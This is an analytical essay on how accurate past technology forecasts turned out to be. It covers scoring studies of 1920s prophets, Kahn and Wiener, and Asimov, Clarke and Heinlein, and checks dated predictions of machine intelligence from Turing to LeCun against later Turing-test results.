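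Timid forecasts were common. Haldane recalled that Wells had expected aeroplanes to be of practical use in war by 1950 and had thought people would laugh at him for saying so, but Italian pilots were dropping bombs in Libya by 1911. Russell's forecasts about meat and water power, however, were far too bold. Progress has also differed too much between fields for a single rate to describe it. Computers have improved enormously, while airliners cruise no faster today than the Boeing 707 did in 1958, as Birkenhead feared.

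### Calculating machines without thinking machines

Russell, the earliest of the four, said the most about machines that do mental work. In his chapter on business he wrote that every important bank probably already used calculating machines. He expected a "numeroscriptor", a calculator combined with a typewriter, to take over arithmetic from clerks and write out the accounts. He hoped for a machine that could turn speech directly into print. He admitted the technology did not exist in any form, but argued that the telephone would have seemed just as impossible a century earlier. Dictation software was on sale by the 1990s, within the hundred years his forecast covered. Russell treated these machines as office equipment and did not suggest that they might think.

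In *Daedalus*, Haldane mentioned Butler's "even more horrible vision" of machines ousting people from mastery of the planet, and asked whether the science of his day was leading there. But he then discussed energy, food and biology, and said nothing about calculating machines. His 1940 essay "Machines That Think" covered electrical calculators and the devices that aimed anti-aircraft guns. Such machines were already in use by then, and Colossus, the British codebreaking computer, was about three years away.

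In his chapters on science, war and industry, Birkenhead came closest to forecasting machine intelligence when he described equipment in telephone exchanges that would count a national vote within twenty minutes. He also described tanks without crews, steered by radio and carrying television cameras. That description fits many drones today fairly well, but in his forecast a general in a control room made every decision. He used "Robot" to mean a human being bred in a laboratory to enjoy drudgery.

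Mace does not mention thinking machines either. He divided the prophets of his time into "mechanists", who imagined better machines for unchanged people, and "vitalists", who wanted to apply science to life itself. Whyte and Bernal both fit the second group. Mace thought the vitalists had the more important message. In a work published 16 years before the Colossus computer, he wrote that mechanical invention was approaching the point where "all that is physically possible will be realized". Low knew more about electronics than most of these writers, but according to Ego Media he treated even amplification as an essentially mechanical problem.

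Like Bernal, these writers did not predict the computer, although they knew about calculators and some wrote about robots. Russell came closest to predicting modern office computing, by imagining extensions of the machines clerks already used, while the writers who thought hardest about the future of the mind expected biology and psychology to change it.

### How Low's forecasts improved with retelling

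Low's predictions became news as 2025 approached, after the family-history company Findmypast collected them from old newspapers. Taub (2025), in *The Spookily Accurate Predictions For 2025 Made 100 Years Ago*, credits him with alluding to smartphones because he wrote of automatic telephones that "get the right number every time", but that sounds more like a description of telephones that avoid wrong numbers. Low also imagined special glasses that would let each member of a cinema audience choose a different film. Taub says this has not happened but suggests that virtual-reality headsets might count.

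These accounts often leave out the forecasts' dates. The Jerusalem Post credits Low with foreseeing the rise of mobile phones, which is fair if the claim is only that they were possible, but he expected them within a "few years" and was wrong by about half a century. Taub also reports that Haldane expected Britain to be covered in wind turbines "one day". Haldane put this four hundred years away, and omitting the date makes the forecast look like a success with no deadline. The same article says he predicted laboratory babies by 2023, although the date in his book is 1951.

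The writers do mention some failures. Taub includes the felt suits, and Weird Universe's *The Year 2025, as foreseen in 1925* (2025) separates the accurate predictions from the bizarre ones. But they can also score failures generously. Popular Science's *8 Absurd Predictions About The Future That Sorta Came True* links breakfast through a feeding tube to yoghurt sold in tubes. Findmypast says another forecaster, James, was right about the four-day week, though he predicted that people would work no more than four hours a day. That would be at most 20 hours over five days, while a four-day week usually means about 32.

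The Taipei Times (2024) also reports a less flattering forecast from 1929, in which Low said it would be centuries before "women approach men in intelligence". Scoring him fairly would require listing all his forecasts, with their dates, before checking whether any had come true.

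## Technology forecasts scored in bulk after the fact

Since 2002, several researchers have collected old forecasts in bulk, by a stated procedure, and checked how many came true, which the newspapers did not do with Low's. This keeps the researchers from picking forecasts because they look brilliant or silly. They still have to decide what counts as a forecast, what its author meant and how accurate it must be to count as correct.

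### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, turned to long-range forecasting in the 1960s. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which became one of the best-known works of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century", so the longest forecast horizon was 33 years.

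Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked each of eight people with scientific backgrounds to score every forecast on the list from 1 to 5. Forecasts that had come true got a 1 if they were remarkable and a 2 if they were good. A 3 meant that a forecast might still come true, and a 4 or 5 meant that it was wrong or baffling. A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower.

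Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45% of the forecasts passed. The panel gave some of its highest marks to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, satellite broadcasts to homes and the pervasive use of computers in business. It gave its lowest marks to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence.

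The pass mark was stricter than it looks. If seven panellists gave a forecast a 2 and the eighth gave it a 3, the average was

(7 × 2 + 3) / 8 = 2.125,

and the forecast failed even though seven of the eight thought it had come true. The panellists also differed greatly in how many forecasts they accepted. They mostly agreed about satellite broadcasts, but not about "new techniques for keeping physically fit", which could describe almost any exercise class.

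Albright divided the list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Each field had only about 11 forecasts on average, so changing one verdict could move a field's score by about nine percentage points. A shift that small can't explain the lead of computers and communication, but it makes small differences between the other fields meaningless. Some of the computer forecasts were also fairly safe, since large companies already ran their payrolls on computers in 1967.

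Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that many to come true. He points to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That implies probabilities between about 17% and 83%, so they must have put the first list above 83%. If they gave each forecast a 90% chance and 45% came true, their average Brier score was

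0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45.

Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Kahn and Wiener's list of "very likely" innovations is hard to read as anything except predictions, although they could object that they never meant to be scored on it. They said elsewhere in the book that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

### A thousand forecasts from three hundred documents

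The US Department of Defense paid for a much larger study, which Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, completed in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents by academics, companies and governments. The team judged 2,092 specific enough to assess and managed to check 1,055. Some of the forecasts were long-range, but many had shorter horizons.

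The team recorded each forecast's method, time horizon and technology, among other things. Forecasts based on numerical trends did better than those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Forecasts about computers and robots did better than those about other technologies. Six of the eight forecasting methods beat a theoretical random guess.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They also found that experts were best at predicting which events would eventually happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This makes sense because an expert may know that a device can work without knowing who will pay for it or how long the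 engineering will take.

Mullins was one of the paper's four authors, and Muehlhauser treats her report as the longer description of the paper's data and analysis. The two works therefore present the same evidence, so their agreement is not a replication.

The main weakness is that nobody assigned forecasters to methods at random. People extend a numerical trend when a measured quantity, such as the price of a component, is already changing steadily, and they ask experts about things that don't exist yet. Quantitative methods may therefore have scored better partly because their users had easier questions. About half of the assessable forecasts also remained unchecked, and if successful technologies leave more records than failed ones, the accuracy of the checked half will overstate the accuracy of the full set.

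Muehlhauser later commissioned Mullins to repeat the exercise with long-range forecasts only, aiming for at least 400. After examining her 2018 study, he decided that nobody should draw major conclusions from it, because it treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in a particular year, even though many were not.

In 1978, for example, a forecaster expected 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 to be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, so the forecast was only about three points too low. Mullins scored it as wrong because the figure had already reached 55% in 1985. Her rule allowed a timing error of 30%. If that means 30% of the horizon, a 12-year forecast had a margin of

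0.3 × 12 = 3.6 years,

and this one was five years out. In another case, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space stations would have in 1985. Mullins gave it an error of 13 years because the stations had already had those antennas in 1972. Forecasts that something would *not* happen fared better. Someone who wrote that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000 was right, but the forecast has no date of arrival to compare with a random guess.

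### Military technology at 20 to 30 years

A 2018 study by Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti covers a period closer to the horizons of interest here. They asked experts to assess forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. The experts rated overall accuracy as quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information did much better than those about technologies with mainly physical effects, such as weapons and vehicles.

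The assessors used only published information, so they could have missed a secret weapon that worked. Military forecasts are also unusual because the governments that read them can pay to make them come true. Muehlhauser lists this study, Albright's, and the one by Fye and colleagues among those with many of the limitations he describes.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics asked why anyone should trust such long-range claims. Karnofsky wanted to look at people who had thought seriously about future technology but weren't famous for being right. He chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he had heard called the "Big Three", and did not search for writers with better or worse records.

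Arb Research, a small consultancy, did the scoring in about eight weeks. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky describes how Arb gathered 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and left out their stories. Arb marked each prediction as right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend to go on. Karnofsky counted only predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

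Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually gave them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. This turns undated claims of possibility into dated ones, so Arb may have marked some "wrong" only because the thing had not happened by a date the author never gave.

Excluding ambiguous cases, 44% of Asimov's predictions were right, compared with 47% of Clarke's and 32% of Heinlein's. Karnofsky found Asimov quite impressive, Clarke solid but harder to judge, and Heinlein bad. Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens for "studying documents and photographs". Clarke predicted in 1949 that there would be robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, wrote that Arb's own view was that the three were not great but not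 terrible.

The three men may be a better sample than a list of celebrated prophets, but selection could still have helped them, because readers might have lost interest in a writer whose imagined future soon looked ridiculous. Asimov also commented publicly on the future, so he was more than a novelist making guesses.

The difficulty ratings are doubtful too. Hard predictions should fail more often, and Heinlein's did, with 1 right out of 17. But Asimov got 48% of his hard predictions right, slightly better than his overall rate, and Clarke got 58% right, much better than his overall rate. Small samples may explain this, or the raters, who knew how things had turned out, may have found it hard to judge how surprising a prediction would have been in 1960.

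### How the scorer changes the score

In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner". Arb marked this prediction wrong because it took him to mean space travel for the public. In the original essay, he was describing elderly people retiring to the Moon. If the sentence refers to any human spaceflight, it looks like a clear success, since Yuri Gagarin orbited the earth 12 years later. Both readings are reasonable, and a scorer's verdict probably depends on whether they have read the page before the sentence.

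Heinlein also predicted that a continent-wide radar network, run by an electronic "brain", would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this correct. A reader objected that autopilots and computers in control centres are not the same as one system flying every plane, and Arb agreed to change the verdict to ambiguous, though the reader thought it should be marked wrong. Arb had offered to pay for such corrections, which makes its data more trustworthy than most, but this prediction still received three different verdicts.

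What happens to ambiguous verdicts matters even more. The table recalculates the three writers' scores from the counts Karnofsky published.

| Writer | Right, wrong, ambiguous | Ambiguous left out | Ambiguous as misses | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23, 29, 14 | 44% | 35% | 45% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129, 148, 48 | 47% | 40% | 47% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19, 41, 7 | 32% | 28% | 34% | 39% |

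Clarke scores higher than Asimov under the first three rules and lower under the last. The choice of rule matters more in small categories. Of Asimov's predictions about what technology would be able to do, 11 were right, 4 were wrong and 8 were ambiguous. His accuracy is 73% if the ambiguous cases are excluded and 48% if they count as misses.

The treatment of partial hits also affects scores for forecasts with much shorter horizons. The State of AI Report, an annual review by a group of investors, makes predictions for the following year and publishes its own grades. It gives its hit rate for the 2018 to 2024 reports as 53%, or 66% "with partial credit". Counting each partial hit as half gives 59%. When the report added its predictions from 2025, with two hits, three misses and five partial hits, the strict rate fell to 48% and the half-credit rate only to 57%.

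Scorers must also decide where one prediction ends and the next begins. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, gave one of Asimov's newspaper articles to two OpenAI language models and asked them to list its predictions about technology. The older model, GPT-4o, found between 6 and 17, depending on the run, and the newer o1 found 12 to 17. In a typical run, the model's list covered 10 of the 14 predictions that Arb had taken from the article, partly because it merged related claims about space. It gave the same score as Arb to 7 of those 10. This is a generous measure of agreement, because Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's. Much better models are now available and could score thousands of old books cheaply, but they would still need a rule for merging claims.

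### Luu's harsher verdict

The software engineer Dan Luu scored a different group of people and got very different results. He started by reading the predictions of the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Only three had made enough checkable predictions for a meaningful percentage. He put the accuracy of the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10%, the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku at 3%.

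Some of these samples were small. Luu read roughly the first half of one book by Kaku, and said the score would rise from 3% to 6% if he gave full credit to a prediction that had received half. That implies he scored only about 15 to 18 predictions, which earned half a point in total. Luu also left out many of Kaku's statements because they said only that something "may" happen, and such claims can't turn out false.

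Luu thought most futurists failed because they applied one or two big ideas to subjects they knew only superficially. Dixon, for instance, saw that telephone lines were getting cheaper and expected homes to have many of them by 2005. He was roughly right about the price, but people bought mobile phones instead. Luu contrasted the futurists with people who knew their subject well, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions about computing right. But most of Yegge's predictions were for only five to ten years ahead, and Luu chose him from memory because he seemed to have a good record. The evidence that expertise helps is therefore much weaker than the evidence against the futurists.

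Luu objected to Karnofsky's conclusion that the record of futurists seems fine. Luu counted near misses as misses, whereas Karnofsky excluded them along with the ambiguous cases. Luu also thought Arb had marked some passages as correct when they predicted nothing, including one that was only a question about whether computers would make professional sport too predictable to be interesting. In his view, Karnofsky repeatedly read the evidence too generously in favour of the conclusion he wanted.

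These objections lower the scores but don't eliminate the gap. Even if every ambiguous case counts as a miss, Asimov scores 35%. To bring him down to Dixon's 10%, a strict reader would also have to throw out 18 of his 23 correct predictions. Luu accepted that the three writers still came out well ahead of his futurists. The rest of the difference probably comes from who the forecasters were and what they chose to predict. Kurzweil and Kaku expected rapid change in almost everything, while many of Clarke's correct predictions were that progress would not be very exciting.

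Luu and Karnofsky also mean different things by a good record. Luu asks whether anyone could rely on a futurist's predictions as written, and clearly no one could for the three he scored. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the world 30 or more years ahead. A record with many failures can meet that lower standard if the successes were hard to foresee, but he admits that he has no benchmark for this and judged by looking at the predictions. He rightly adds that recent AI forecasts involve far more work than the three writers' casual remarks, but Kahn and Wiener drew on five years of work at a research institute and had a hit rate similar to Asimov's.

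### Why accuracy is hard to measure

Muehlhauser's 2019 review explains why more studies of the same kind may not settle the matter. Two of his reasons are vague wording and missing probabilities, both mentioned at the start with Butler and Bernal. Without probabilities, neither Albright nor Arb could measure calibration properly. Karnofsky did not ask Arb to estimate the three writers' confidence. He thinks past forecasters were often overconfident, but he treats that as separate from whether they had interesting things to say.

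Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One forecaster predicted in 1967 that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older by 2000. Mullins found two sources to check this against, but their figures differed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and older. The problem is worse for longer-range forecasts, since an agency may stop measuring something long before the forecast falls due.

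Muehlhauser adds that it is usually hard to tell how difficult the original forecasts were. The economist Bryan Caplan has reported winning all 23 of the bets he had settled, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. That takes good judgment, but the same policy would almost never identify a major change in advance. Comparing Caplan with Asimov would require knowing how likely each prediction seemed when he made it. Muehlhauser suggests comparing forecasts with a poll of educated people taken at the time, or with a straight-line extension of the previous trend. Hardly any old forecasting exercises included such a poll, and it is too late to conduct one, but researchers can still extend a trend where the old data survive.

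He also doubts that past forecasters tried very hard to be accurate. Even for the most prominent studies he found, apparently no one connected with the study had ever checked the forecasts, and forecasters who don't expect to be checked risk little by making bold predictions.

Finally, the samples may not represent the forecasts that people want to judge today. For the 2018 study, Muehlhauser looked for careful documents written after about 1965 for serious readers, such as government agencies, so a good result would have revealed little about popular books like Kaku's. Arb's sample has the opposite limitation because it consists of remarks by entertainers.

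### Patterns across the studies

The best-supported pattern is that forecasts about computing and information technology were more accurate than forecasts about other fields. It appears in Albright's study, the Tauri Group's data and Kott and Perconti's military forecasts, which come from different authors and decades. This is probably because chips kept getting cheaper and faster for half a century, so even overly bold forecasts about computers came true before long. But the successful forecasts on Kahn and Wiener's list were about how widely people would use computers and communication, which is very different from predicting when a computer will think.

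The idea that experts predict feasibility better than timing rests on the Tauri Group's data alone. Arb's scoring can't test it, because most of the predictions had no dates. Some 1920s forecasts fit the idea, such as Low's pocket wireless, which arrived later than predicted, and Haldane's wind power, which arrived earlier. But these are individual cases, and other forecasts from the period proved impossible or unwanted. Among these studies, the evidence that forecasts do better when they use numerical trends or cover short horizons also comes from the Tauri Group's data.

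Karnofsky's tables also show, though he did not emphasize it, that the three science fiction writers were better at predicting what technology would be able to do than how it would interact with the economy or culture. Together, they were right in 51% of the clear cases on the first kind of question but only 35% of the time on the second, and each of the three did worse on the second. Clarke made 71% of the clear predictions, so this is largely a finding about him, but it fits Dixon's mistake about telephone lines and Bernal's mistakes about why people would go into space.

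Karnofsky also noticed that hit rates often fall between 40% and 50%, as they do for Albright's panel and two of Arb's three writers. This may be a coincidence, since a hit rate depends on how bold the forecasters chose to be and what the scorers chose to count. Karnofsky cites two other papers that report overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37%, and says such numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were.

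## Dated predictions of machine intelligence since 1950

Forecasts about computers did better than most in the bulk studies, but they were mainly about how people would use computers. A much smaller group of researchers predicted that machines would match human thought, and most of them gave a date. The best-known of these predictions are not a fair sample, because writers on the history of AI like to repeat the embarrassing ones. The predictions are still worth checking, since the original wording survives and most of the deadlines have passed.

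### Turing's fifty years

Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with an imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, then says which is which. Turing believed that "in about fifty years' time" people would be able to program computers to play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes.

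*Who are you?* (2026), a paper on AI imitations of particular people, points out that the 70% was part of this forecast, not the pass mark for the test. To meet the forecast, the machine only had to fool the interrogator in 30% of games. An interrogator who guesses is wrong half the time, so the machine could meet it and still be a noticeably worse imitator than a real person.

Turing admitted that he had no very convincing arguments, but he did have a calculation. He thought the game would need about a billion binary digits of storage, half the capacity of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Electronic parts already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, so the main problem was programming. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people like him would need

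10⁹ / (60 × 1,000 × 365) ≈ 46 years,

if they never took a day off or threw anything away. He wanted a quicker method and suggested programming a simple "child" machine, then teaching it.

Computers with a billion bits of memory, about 125 megabytes, were common by 2000, but no program was known to play the game that well. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled 10 of 30 judges at an event in London, just over 30%. If it had fooled two fewer, it would have fallen below 30%. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* denies that it passed. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reported a clearer result. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a person in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. However, the interrogator in each game talked to only one partner, and the 49.7% comes from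 the most successful of several sets of instructions given to GPT-4.

In 2025 Jones and Bergen ran the game with three players, as Turing had described it. According to Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, the researchers recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online platform, and randomly assigned them to be interrogators or human partners. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for five minutes, then judged which was human. The researchers instructed some models to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang.

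| Model | Interrogators chose the machine as the human | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% | 27% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 56% | 44% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without persona | 38% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 36% | 64% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% |

UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* stresses that the models did much worse without the persona. This matters to whether people can tell machines from humans, but not to Turing's forecast, because interrogators correctly identified GPT-4.5 and LLaMa less than 70% of the time with or without the persona. Longer conversations did not help interrogators much. When Jones and Bergen gave 205 new participants fifteen minutes, GPT-5 passed as the human in 59% of games and LLaMa in 56%.

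The forecast therefore came true about 25 years late, and Turing underestimated how much storage the game would need. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each, or 6,500 times the storage he specified. His idea of teaching a machine instead of writing every instruction by hand was right.

In a BBC discussion in January 1952, Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, according to IEEE Spectrum. The interrogators in 2025 could ask whatever they liked. If questioning for five or fifteen minutes, as they did, is enough, Turing's 1950 forecast was 25 years too optimistic and his 1952 forecast was 27 years too pessimistic. If he meant longer questioning by experts, the 1952 forecast is still open.

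### Simon and Newell's ten years

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had written some of the first AI programs when Simon addressed a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. The published version of the talk, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), made four predictions for the next ten years. Three were that a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it, that one would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and that one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. The fourth was about psychology.

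*1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) quotes at length Simon and Newell's reasons for their ten-year forecast. With their colleague J. C. Shaw, they had a program that found proofs in logic. Other programs could tell the letter A from the letter O, play "a pretty fair game of checkers" and handle the rudiments of chess. Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few", but he thought research was moving fast enough to justify the ten-year horizon.

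IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, about 29 and a half years after the prediction's deadline. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a contemporary who had read about Simon and Newell's chess program and laughed at the prediction because he "knew too much about chess".

The theorem prediction is harder to score because it depends on what counts as "important". In October 1996 a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. If that counts, the prediction came true 29 years late. A stricter judge might count only the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released in October 2026, which would make the prediction 59 years late. The conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The computer scientist Scott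 Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the construction completely new.

Under a strict definition, the machines arguably did not discover these theorems, because people had already stated both as conjectures. This objection does not apply to OpenAI's November 2026 result, in which its AI proved that the time needed to multiply large matrices grows with an exponent of exactly 9/4, when many researchers had expected 2. Using the date of this result instead makes almost no difference to the delay.

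A few months after Simon's speech, Fortune (1958) published a more cautious version of the same forecast, saying that a computer might "someday" discover and prove a new theorem. The forecast came true, and it could not have been late because it gave no date, but readers could not tell from it whether to expect the theorem in ten years or seventy.

In 1957 Simon said that a competent judge already found the music of the ILLIAC computer "aesthetically interesting", so his prediction about computer music required only somewhat stronger approval from a few more judges. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's program for one by Bach. This was 30 years after Simon's deadline, but the listeners were not critics and the program recombined patterns from Bach's own music.

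Simon predicted in 1957 that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs", as quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein. The prediction failed. Some psychologists do write their theories as programs, but most do not. Conversable Economist ends the quotation after "qualitative statements", which changes the prediction into one that was already true, because most psychological theories in 1957 consisted of qualitative statements.

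### Machines that can do everything

Simon's best-known forecast was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to his 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation*, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) traces it to 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level machine intelligence, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs.

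That doubt seems too generous, because Simon could consistently believe that machines would be able to do everything and that people would still have work. Someone who is worse than a machine at every job still has a comparative advantage in the jobs where the gap is smallest. His claim about machines' abilities was false in 1980 and still is, since no machine can do all the work of a plumber or a nurse. He was much better at guessing which jobs people would keep. His list included manual work in rough surroundings, operating earth-moving equipment and face-to-face services.

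The British mathematician I. J. Good made several forecasts that a machine would soon surpass people. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until sometime between about 1972 and 1989. The estimate assumed that someone would build one within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. By 1970 his date was about 1994, give or take ten years.

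Between 1959 and 1970, Good moved his central date 15 years later. All the ranges have passed without such a machine. Today's systems surpass almost everyone at some intellectual activities, but not at every one. Only his claim about the hundred years to 2059 is still open. He expected a sudden change because he thought a good enough machine could design a better one. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, also quotes his argument that the consequences were large enough to discuss even if the chance was small. He hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

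In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, wrote that he was convinced that "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" within a generation. He based this forecast on programs that played games and handled a little mathematics and ordinary language. A generation is usually 25 or 30 years, so the forecast came due between 1992 and 1997, when computers could barely hold a conversation. It is much easier to defend in 2026, about 30 years after that, because AI systems now write software and prove famous conjectures, though people will disagree about how many abilities machines still lack.

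In 1970 *Life* magazine attributed a still bolder forecast to Minsky, that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist "in from three to eight years". He denied having said it, and the forecast probably isn't his. Muehlhauser finds other reasons to distrust the article, including a reference to "Ronald Turing" and an account of a robot exploring the Moon when the real one could barely travel down a straight corridor. If the words were the journalist's, the quotation shouldn't count among the field's failed predictions.

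### How common the optimism was

Muehlhauser read histories of AI and found the original sources of many predictions to check the common argument that researchers have repeatedly promised human-level machines, so nobody should believe the latest promises. He concluded that some early researchers did expect such machines within a couple of decades, and that this optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. But nearly all early publications contained nothing about how fast the field would move. Optimists may have been more willing than sceptics to publish dates.

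After about 1973, few experts treated human-level machine intelligence as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow tasks. One configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Senior researchers warned in 1984 that expectations were too high and that an "AI winter" might follow.

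If Muehlhauser is right, it is a mistake to count the 1980s as a second failure to deliver human-level machines. The collection of forecasts he used supports him, since it contains only three predictions of human-level machine intelligence from 1971 to 1992. But this evidence is not conclusive, because he came across others that the collection's compilers had missed.

Some contemporaries doubted the early optimists. At a panel discussion in 1961, Minsky said he would bet that an existing computer, the IBM 704, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Labs, asked, "Will I live so long?" Muehlhauser thinks he might have believed the optimists if he had studied the question at the time for fewer than 15 hours, but probably not after 40, though he admits hindsight makes it hard to be sure.

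The AI pioneer John McCarthy was more cautious by 1977, when he guessed that machine intelligence would take "five to 500 years", which meant any date from 1982 to 2477. The range honestly expressed his uncertainty, but it was little help to anyone making plans unless he also said which dates he thought more likely.

### The sceptics

In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy. He predicted that early successes would lead to grand claims and then to unexpected difficulties, and that good chess programs were a long way off. He argued that people recognize objects and resolve ambiguous sentences by using context, often unconsciously, and that computers of the time had no similar ability.

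Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call Dreyfus's forecasts astoundingly prescient. They note that he had no background in AI, so people in 1965 had good reasons to prefer the experts. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be badly informed, but changed his mind after reading it.

Dreyfus went wrong in two ways. Chess programs improved faster than he expected, and in 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, an MIT program. He also wrote that the boundary of what computers could do "may be near", and that researchers would eventually need machines that were not digital. Digital computers now handle ambiguous language well. Muehlhauser defends him by arguing that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with explicit rules in the style of the 1960s. On that reading he was right, but Armstrong and colleagues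 think he was predicting a limit on AI itself. His advice to look beyond digital machines supports their reading.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was a more careful sceptic. In 1963 he expected nothing spectacular from simulated networks of nerve cells "within the next decade or two", and he was right. But he thought that recognizing patterns might require machines in which groups of components, rather than single parts, did each job. Modern neural networks work much like this, though they run on ordinary chips. Shannon probably made the fewest mistakes of the forecasters here, perhaps because he gave few dates.

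The British mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for a government research council in 1973. He argued that programs that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones, because the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially. Over the next 25 years, he expected industrial automation and computer studies of the brain to advance separately, and attempts to combine them in a general-purpose robot to fade. In a televised debate that year, he called such a robot "a mirage".

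Nobody had built a general-purpose robot by 1998, so Lighthill's 25-year forecast held. His report led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities, which could have helped to make the forecast come true. That can't be the main explanation, because American researchers kept more of their funding and didn't build one either. Since 1998, however, neural networks have brought ideas from brain research into general-purpose systems, so anyone who took Lighthill's word "mirage" to mean "never" would have been badly misled.

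Later sceptics have had less success. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told *The New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the board game Go, "maybe even longer". Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, less than 19 years later.

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that a system trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He said even a "GPT-5000" would not learn this, because no text explains something so obvious. He chose the example because he thought it was out of reach, but chatbots were answering the question correctly within about a year. One correct answer doesn't refute his wider point that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world.

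Researchers in Finland made a similar mistake in a much shorter-term prediction. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a Turing test in Finnish. Segersven and Henttonen had registered in advance a prediction that judges would spot the machine more often than chance, because its command of Finnish language and culture would be weaker. In 36 games, the judges' final answers were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

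### Two forecasts that are still open

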